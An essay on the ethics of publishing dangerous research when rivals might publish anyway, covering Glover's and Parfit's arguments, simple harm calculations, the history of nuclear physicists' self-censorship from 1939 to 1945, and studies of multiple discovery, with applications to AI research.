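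Williams is sceptical about such effects. He thinks people often invent them to reach a respectable conclusion, and he notes that George's decision is too private to set much of a precedent. Glover partly agrees. He says a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects might not outweigh the salary. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of Glover's paper, interprets him as saying that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. On that view the excuse is sometimes sound, though much less often than people use it.

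Glover distinguishes acts with tiny effects from acts with none. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, the bandits have some moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave convinced that none of them has done any harm, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit as having done a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

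Much AI research resembles the second raid. A hundred papers may each make cloned voices imperceptibly more convincing and together make the fraud possible, so none of the researchers can say that their paper contributed nothing. But the principle doesn't refute the claim that somebody else would have published the same paper. Every extra bean stolen makes the villagers hungrier, whereas a second paper on a method that everyone already has adds little or nothing. Glover compares acts like publishing that second paper to votes for a candidate who has already won.

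### Parfit on harms that have more than one cause

Some harms are overdetermined, meaning that more than one act would have been enough to cause them. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, sets out the problem for people who judge acts by their consequences, who can condemn an act only if it made a difference. When enough people act in the same way, the result can be terrible even though no single person made a difference, so it seems that nobody did wrong.

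The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His case is like that of the two hunters, except that the gunmen are murderers and Parfit is the victim. It would be absurd to conclude that neither gunman acts wrongly, so Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he limited the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

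If two laboratories publish the same dangerous method on the same day, each can truthfully say that the other's paper would have been enough to make it public. Parfit's principle gives a sensible answer here, which is to judge the two publications together, because the laboratories jointly released the method and could have jointly withheld it.

The excuse works less well in the more common case where a rival is six months behind and drops the project when the first paper appears. The rival has published nothing, so there is no second act to combine with the author's. The author is pointing to something another person would have done, which seems a weaker excuse than pointing to a second gunman who fired.

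Parfit later abandoned his solution. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unpublished draft that he marked as very rough towards the end, he says that the mistake had been his own. He distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. Given all the facts, neither gunman does wrong individually, because neither shortens the victim's life. But blame depends on what they intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer.

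*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a more recent chapter on such cases, also rejects Parfit's earlier view. It argues that people's intentions help determine whether they act wrongly and whether they are liable to be punished or to pay compensation.

Most researchers intend no harm, so on Parfit's later view their blame depends mainly on what they had reason to believe. Learning about a rival years later doesn't reduce it, just as a gunman who learns at his trial that there was a second shooter is no less guilty of trying to kill. People usually decide in hindsight that somebody else would have done it, as Hinton did, but this excuses only those who had good grounds for believing it when they published.

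### A hundred units of harm a year

Suppose people misuse a published method and cause 100 units of harm a year. If the author hadn't published it, a rival would have done so six months later. Suppose also that a good defence ends the misuse ten years after the author's paper, and would have arrived on the same date whether or not the author published. The misuse then causes 1,000 units of harm in total, compared with 950 if the author had not published.

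Under the strict version of the excuse, the author is responsible for none of this harm, because somebody else would have published the method anyway. People who judge acts only by their results could accept that if the rival had been ready on the same day. But if the rival was six months behind, the excuse is mistaken, because publishing earlier caused extra harm.

On the acceleration view, the author is responsible for 50 units. Acceleration is how much sooner an act makes something happen that would have happened later anyway, here half a year at 100 units a year. Parfit's remark that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life supports this view. No murderer can plead that the victim would have died eventually anyway, because the murderer took the time in between. The people defrauded in the first six months have a similar complaint against the author.

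The figure of 50 depends on the defence arriving on a fixed date. If banks start work on a defence only when they see the first attacks, as they might, early publication also ends the misuse sooner. If publication brings the misuse forward by *a* years and the defence forward by *d* years, the extra harm is 100 × (*a* − *d*). With *a* and *d* both equal to half a year, the same total harm happens earlier. The extra harm is larger than 50 if misuse keeps growing, because at every later date the misuse is six months further along than it would have been.

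Authors also rarely know how far behind their rivals are. Suppose an author thinks somebody else is equally likely to publish in six months or in five years. The average is 2.75 years, so the expected harm from publishing now is 275 units if the defence date is fixed. The excuse is therefore much weaker for a researcher who vaguely feels that somebody would eventually publish the method than for one who has seen a rival's draft.

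On the contribution view, the author is responsible for a share of all 1,000 units. This matches how most of us judge the two gunmen, and it fits Hart and Honoré's test of contribution. Williams's principle also supports this view, because the author published the method and the rival didn't.

But the view doesn't determine how large the share is. If shares are equal, the author's is 100 units among ten contributors and 25 among forty, which are double and half the figure on the acceleration view. Equal shares would also treat the author as no better or worse than the fraudster. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) makes the related complaint that Parfit's book assumes there is an easy way to get from the effects of a whole set of acts to each person's responsibility.

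Parfit thought that dividing an outcome into shares was a mistake. In his example, four people are about to rescue 100 trapped miners and need no help. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the rescuers share the credit equally, joining looks better, because the fifth person would be credited with 20 lives instead of ten. But joining would save nobody extra, and the ten would die. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives the opposite case, in which two people save two lives that neither could have saved alone. Each rescuer should count both lives, because neither life would have been saved without that rescuer's help.

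Some philosophers also refuse to divide blame into shares, and think that everyone who knowingly joins in a killing is fully responsible for it. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* applies this to a stoning, where every villager who throws a stone is guilty of the murder even if half as many stones would have been enough. The case for full responsibility is much weaker for an author who unknowingly helps a stranger commit fraud, because the villagers know they are joining in a killing.

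The acceleration view is the most useful when a researcher is deciding whether to publish, because it measures what the decision would change. It counts benefits the same way, so if the method also does 300 units of good a year, publishing six months early adds 150 units of good and 50 of harm. If the method does more harm than good, publishing early makes things worse, even if only for six months. A rival close behind makes the decision matter less, but a harmful publication still does harm. The contribution view is more convincing about what an author owes afterwards, such as helping to fix the problem, and that doesn't require calculating an exact share.

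### Deciding as if for the whole field

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, think researchers should set the excuse aside altogether. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others protect against misuse. One factor is whether would-be attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it independently or by getting it from other attackers. Both possibilities reduce the harm that publication does.

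Attackers might also get the method from another research group that publishes it soon afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility when deciding whether to publish, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should also ignore the similar argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print.

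It makes sense to count an attacker's own discovery but ignore another researcher's, because researchers can adopt a common practice and attackers won't join it. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous method, and each publishes because it expects the other nine to do so. All ten predictions are correct, but only because all ten laboratories acted on them. Something like this happened in 2019, when OpenAI was holding back its GPT-2 language model. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They showed that the model was easy to copy, but they also made OpenAI's restraint less effective.

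A common rule also protects researchers from their own wishful thinking. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use the excuse when they stand to gain from the act. Researchers who estimate how close their rivals are will get the credit if they publish, so they will find it easy to believe that one of them is about to finish.

The rule resembles the question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover thought was no help against the excuse. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. If every chemist took weapons work, the result might be terrible. If chemists took it only where an equally able person would otherwise do so, nothing would change, and the excuse would still stand. Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this by leaving out what other researchers will do. Glover's objection to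 leaving this out is that what others do affects the result. His example is a country that asks what would happen if every country disarmed, disarms alone, and is destroyed.

### The lone abstainer

A researcher who withholds a result while everyone else publishes may lose a job or a doctorate and prevent nothing, though they don't risk destruction. Parfit raises the same difficulty in his 1988 draft. If withholding requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will do the same, a person should withhold, since it might help and can't hurt. If it does require a sacrifice, the person has to consider how likely the others are to join in.

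Suppose two laboratories have the same method ready, and its misuse would again cause 100 units of harm a year. Each laboratory that withholds it for a year loses 5 units, counting its lost credit and the good the method would have done. If both publish, the total loss is 100. If only one withholds, the total is 105, because the harm happens anyway. If both withhold, it is 10. Each laboratory is right to publish if it is sure that the other will, even though it would be far better if both withheld.

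But laboratories are seldom that sure. A laboratory that withholds always loses 5 units and saves 100 if the other laboratory also withholds, so withholding is worthwhile whenever the chance of the other doing so is above 5%. The odds soon get worse with more laboratories. If there are nine others, each with an independent 50% chance of withholding, all nine will withhold only about once in 500 times. Withholding is then not worthwhile unless it also encourages others to withhold.

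The objection is also weaker when rivals are further behind. A researcher six months ahead who withholds alone still prevents 50 units of harm, ten times the sacrifice in this example. A researcher one week ahead prevents about 2 units, which is less than the sacrifice. So withholding alone "prevents nothing" only when somebody else is very close, and even then it could be worthwhile if others have a reasonable chance of following.

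Fairness is also a reason to withhold a method when others are withholding it. Glover discusses an example from Lyons in which people push a car uphill. Someone who stops pushing makes it harder for the rest, whereas someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off. Publishing a method that others are withholding is closer to no longer pushing the car, because it makes their sacrifice pointless and takes the credit they gave up.

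Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore a good way to choose a practice for the field, but a poor guide for one researcher if the field has no such practice and won't adopt one. That researcher still has options besides publishing or staying silent. For example, a laboratory can tell its rivals that it has a dangerous result and offer to withhold it if they do the same. The offer makes the others more likely to withhold, and the laboratory loses little if they refuse. This works only if the laboratory knows who its rivals are and they all keep their word.

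## How nuclear physicists tried to withhold their results, 1939 to 1945

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, asked his rivals at the few laboratories able to study nuclear chain reactions to withhold their results, so that German scientists could not use them to build an atomic bomb. Most agreed, but a group in Paris refused and the plan collapsed. American physicists tried again in 1940 and succeeded. Many of the physicists' letters, telegrams and later recollections survive, so we know a good deal about why they agreed or refused, and something about how much difference the secrecy made.

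### Fission, chain reactions and moderators

A uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. This is called fission, and it releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained their results.

If a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on. If each fission causes *k* more on average, a single fission leads to *kⁿ* fissions in the *n*th round. When *k* is 2, about 80 rounds are enough to split half a kilogram of uranium, but when *k* is below 1, the chain dies out. Some neutrons escape from the uranium, and other atoms absorb some without splitting, so each fission must release well over one neutron to keep the reaction going. At the start of 1939, nobody had measured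 how many neutrons each fission released.

Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon. Heavy water was scarce, and graphite, though plentiful, usually contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

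A reactor can make plutonium, one of the two materials that work in a bomb. The other is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest.

### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew of a process that could sustain one. That year Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace speculation about atomic energy back to the discovery of radioactivity and think Rutherford was irritated by how wild it had become.

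Szilard patented his idea in Britain in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, treats this as an attempt to control how others used the work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), says he thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British authorities in the idea. According to Wellerstein, Szilard had no experimental support, was planning to start with the wrong elements, and came across as "kind of a crank".

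In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent, and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had predicted that people would think it premature to act until it was too late. By December 1938 he had lost faith in the chain reaction and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned of fission and cancelled the request.

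His experience shows why a pact is hard to time. It would have been easiest to keep in 1935, when hardly anybody was working on the problem, but the sceptics had the better scientific argument then.

### Fermi's objection

Szilard was in New York when the news of fission arrived in January 1939. He wanted to reach the two people he thought most likely to see that it might release neutrons: Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee who had just joined Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. But he caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Meanwhile, Fermi discussed the possible release of neutrons at a private meeting in Washington.

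Szilard asked another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that the subject should be kept secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard took to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

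On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had not decided, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and published.

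In March, two teams at Columbia, one led by Fermi, found that fission does release neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, as German troops were occupying what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and pressed for secrecy. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

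Almost at once they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also argued that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs. His point about knowledge was fair, but he left out the recognition and often the funding that a group gets by publishing alone, which were a large part of what worried the French.

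### The telegrams to Paris

Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia. While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to get everyone else to agree to a delay. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who knew Halban well, cabled him to ask whether Joliot would delay publication too. Under the proposal, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that they could prove who had found something first, but the journals would not print the papers until they were clearly harmless. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

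Others responded more favorably than Fermi had at first. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such important results from military experts, but he agreed to take part. So did a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

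The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard answered that those results concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, and repeated his request. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and thought they should publish.

Joliot gave his reasons in a letter on 19 April, now among the papers of Joliot and Szilard. He wrote that he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's concern, but that other people were working on the problem, and scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy a chain reaction could release. He said these were his only reasons. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. Taken literally, that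 condition would have included the German laboratories from which Szilard wanted to keep the results.

Weart reports that the French team later recalled motives Joliot had left out of his letter. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The team feared that others would publish first and that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which it expected long before any bomb. It also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written.

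They were probably right to doubt that the pact would hold, because Fermi had never wanted it. But poor organisation was part of the trouble. Szilard had promised a cable in his letter, but it didn't come for eight weeks, and Fermi's letter made it seem that he was about to publish.

Pegram decided that Columbia should publish after all. According to Szilard's reminiscences, this was partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. When Rabi found that Goldhaber knew about the results, he took this as proof that they had leaked.

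### What the April paper set off

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. The Columbia teams had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the war office. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, a week after the paper appeared. Weart thinks the paper may have encouraged Soviet research too.

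Once the news of fission was out, the idea of a chain reaction was nearly impossible to contain. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer, then teaching in California, each saw within about a week of one another that fission might allow one. In the previous six years, only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. Badash and colleagues found that it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought a hugely destructive bomb closer, although most physicists thought the next generation would have to build it.

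But a measurement is harder to obtain than an idea. Weart notes that few laboratories had the skill, equipment and interest to count the neutrons released in fission, and that only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were then doing so. If both had kept silent, the British and German letters of April 1939 might have come months later. War was five months away, so a delay of that length could have mattered, but nobody can say how soon a German laboratory would have made the measurement.

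### How the Americans succeeded in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy. He also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they had not yet made a name for themselves. In April 1940 an admiral observing the committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

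Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a reactor of uranium and graphite could work, and asked the editor to delay publication. He also used the paper to press the government to act. Albert Einstein passed word to the White House that it would be published unless the government stepped in, and the government then called another meeting of its committee. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a doctoral student working with Fermi, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof.

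That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough that graphite might serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had decided in favour of publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the result, and he did.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written. It predicted that the common form of uranium, uranium-238, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Weart says Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard asked him to delay publication and gave the impression that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, although it hardly existed yet.

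On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen any connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The case shows a weakness of leaving publication decisions to authors, who can withhold a dangerous result only if they recognise the danger.

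Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then found a better method. He had recently joined the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and he persuaded it to set up a committee on publication. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, editors who had doubts about a paper on uranium sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to the other members of his subcommittee, who included Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor their decision. They let harmless papers through. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful.

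Breit promised that authors whose papers were held back could eventually publish them with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had made much the same offer in 1939, but people now accepted it, in large part because of the war. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit also had the backing of a respected institution, and he needed the consent of only a few American editors, because the other countries with leading laboratories were at war and had already stopped publishing. The task became easier still as most nuclear physicists joined secret war work and wrote few papers that needed screening.

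### Whether the carbon secret mattered

Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then relied on heavy water for its reactor experiments and never obtained enough. On Weart's account, if German physicists had seen Fermi's figure, they would have realised that Bothe's was wrong and gone back to graphite.

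Later research makes this much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went through the wartime reports and recalculated the results. They give neutron absorption in millibarns, where a higher number means more absorption. Bothe and a colleague measured 9.2 for Siemens graphite, the purest carbon that German industry made in bulk. They then burned some of the graphite and tested the ash to find out how much of the absorption was due to impurities. The ash accounted for 1.7, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself.

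Most of the boron had escaped during the burning, so the ash test missed it. Fermi had run the same test in New York about two weeks earlier and found a similar shortfall, which puzzled his colleagues. Both teams also used an incorrect prewar value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures too high. Using modern values, Park and colleagues get absorption figures of 7.7 for the Siemens graphite, 4.1 for the purified graphite that an American company later made for Fermi's first reactor, and 3.2 for pure carbon.

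So Bothe's conclusion held for the graphite he could get, though not for pure carbon. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, and even the corrected figure is only just below that. Within months another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in the Siemens graphite. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

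The Americans solved this problem partly by luck. They found that an oil company in Pennsylvania produced unusually pure coke, the raw material for graphite, and the government gave their order the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and did not have enough coke of any kind for making steel. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany's choice of heavy water was rational in the circumstances.

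The Germans would also have learned less from Fermi's figure than Weart supposed. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had already predicted the same value for carbon, 3.0 millibarns, in a report to the German army in 1939. Park and colleagues think that Fermi got so close to the modern value through errors in his method, and physicists in Chicago got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Publication could still have led Heisenberg's colleagues to trust his prediction and look harder for purer graphite. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of it in 1940, but Fermi's reactor used hundreds of tons.

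Ord notes that Soviet physicists worked out how well graphite slows neutrons and published the figure in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have had more readers. The figure was of little use to the Soviets themselves, because they considered only reactors in which the uranium and graphite were evenly mixed, and these don't work with natural uranium. Szilard had realised in July 1939 that separate lumps of uranium in a lattice would be much more efficient. The Soviets thought of this only in 1943, after their spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Szilard's unpublished paper on reactor design may therefore have been a more valuable secret than the graphite figure.

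Keeping plutonium secret had mixed results. German physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, and the British had it by early 1941. The Germans looked for the element but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount. The Soviets learned of plutonium from spies in 1943, and only then made use of McMillan and Abelson's paper, which had been in print for three years. Turner's silence may have kept the idea from them for a while, though they had also missed McMillan and Abelson's closely related paper.

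### What silence gave away

The secrecy itself alerted the Soviets. Ord writes that they noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the United States must be working on a bomb. He dates this to 1940, but the best-known instance is from 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flerov found no recent Western papers on fission and wrote to Stalin about it. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. They might have kept some of the missing scientists publishing on harmless topics, but that would have taken time from people they badly needed.

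Silence of this kind reveals that a project exists, but not how to carry it out. Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets for governments, however, was that a bomb was possible. Nobody knew whether building one would take years or decades, and a country that gave up halfway would have nothing to show for its money. Anyone who knew that the project could succeed could invest with much more confidence. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 proved to everyone that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately.

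Once the United States had used the atomic bomb, withholding papers could no longer hide the fact that one could be built. AI companies face a milder version of this problem. Releasing a much better model shows competitors that such a model can be built, even if the company publishes nothing about how.

### The Smyth Report and the withheld papers

On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released Smyth's account, known as the Smyth Report. It explained a good deal about separating uranium, building reactors and making plutonium, but left out implosion, the difficult method of setting off a plutonium bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had commissioned the report because thousands of scientists would soon go home and he expected them to talk. They could discuss what was in the report, and the government could prosecute anybody who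 revealed more.

According to Ord, the report would have greatly helped most countries, but the Soviets already knew much of it from their spies and mainly used it to check what they had been told. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

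The physicists who withheld their work still got credit for it. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters from the spring of 1946, when John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, had 18 withheld papers ready to print. They included two reports on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in early 1941. Tate judged that the shorter papers contained nothing that the Smyth Report had not already indicated. Many of the papers appeared that April, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. The five-year delay did these physicists little harm, partly because their whole field had stopped publishing at the same time.

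Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, considers the campaign for self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution. It got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Between 1939 and 1943, control passed gradually from individuals and journals to civilian officials and then to the army. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

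Grace later wrote a longer study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. The patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to withhold theirs, and they probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events might have gone). But this may not have made much difference, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

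That seems a fair verdict, and later research on graphite supports its last part. The verdict does not count against Szilard's judgement in 1940, because he could not have known then that Germany was short of coke or that its army would lose interest. He did know that German scientists had discovered fission and that Germany was at war, and he was asking his colleagues for a delay that would do most of them little harm.

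## How soon others make the same discovery, and how much publication speeds them up

Szilard could only guess how long a German laboratory would need to repeat the measurements his colleagues withheld. Researchers who say someone else would have published their result anyway are making a similar guess. Sociologists and economists have studied how often scientists duplicate each other's discoveries, and how much a field slows down when it loses access to other people's results. Their evidence suggests that it might take decades for someone else to make a typical discovery, but much less time for an important one that many people are looking for. In AI, others have sometimes made the same discovery within months.

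### Lists of multiple discoveries

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventors are. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to railways, which led Ogburn and Thomas to ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

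By 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton had a longer list, with 264 cases, a figure the economist Carolyn Stein cites in her lectures. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That number changes over time. Backpropagation, for example, had far fewer potential discoverers in 1986 than a new training method has today. Merton also suspected that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been made by others too if rivals hadn't given up when they saw the result in print.

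Lists like these cannot show how common multiples are, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. Their standard for what counts as the same discovery is also loose. Ogburn and Thomas list five claimants to the invention of the steamboat, who built different boats over more than twenty years. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* says critics attacked the list for this kind of imprecision.

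The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that even a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with a good deal of luck. In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), he used 579 cases, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 26 had more. If many people independently try to make each discovery, and each has a small chance of success, the number who succeed, *k*, follows a Poisson distribution, with probability *μᵏe^(−μ)/k!*, where *μ* is the average number of discoverers. With *μ* at about 0.8, the formula gives roughly the mix of pairs, triples and larger groups on Simonton's list.

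It also implies that 36% of possible discoveries have one discoverer, 19% have several, and 45% have none. We can't check the last figure, because we can't count the discoveries nobody made. But chance alone could produce plenty of discoveries made by several people, even if many others would not have been made without their one discoverer.

### Scooped scientists and idea twins

In structural biology, we can measure how often scientists duplicate each other's work, because there is a record of what teams finished before they could see a rival's version. Researchers who determine a protein's three-dimensional shape have to upload it to the Protein Data Bank before a journal will print their paper, and the bank keeps the upload confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 races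 between 1999 and 2017 in which a team uploaded its structure before a competitor's version of the same or a very similar protein became public. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. In one of them, a team in Irvine, California, uploaded its structure a week before a team in Leiden did, and the Irvine version came out two months earlier.

The 5% counts only cases where both teams had nearly finished. It leaves out teams still working when a competitor published, and Hill and Stein also dropped pairs that came out within two weeks of each other, because it was unclear who was first. The true rate of duplication is therefore higher. But a protein has one correct structure, so two teams are more likely to reach the same answer than in a field like AI, where several designs may do the same job.

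Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a rival would scoop them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, while the actual rate was about 3%. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the gap suggests that researchers who use the excuse that somebody else was about to publish can sincerely believe it and usually be wrong.

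Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations to look for duplicate discoveries. When two papers report the same discovery, later authors tend to cite them side by side in the same brackets. He wrote an algorithm to search for such pairs in the biomedical literature and found 10,927, which he calls idea twins. He also measured how similar the twins' wording was and how many months apart they appeared.

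The pairs make up only about 0.03% of the papers in the database, but Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, why that figure is little guide to the overall rate. The algorithm can recognise a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and it has access to the full text of at least three papers that cite both. It also misses twins when later authors credited only one of them. Bikard's collection is better suited to studying what happens to twins than to estimating how common they are.

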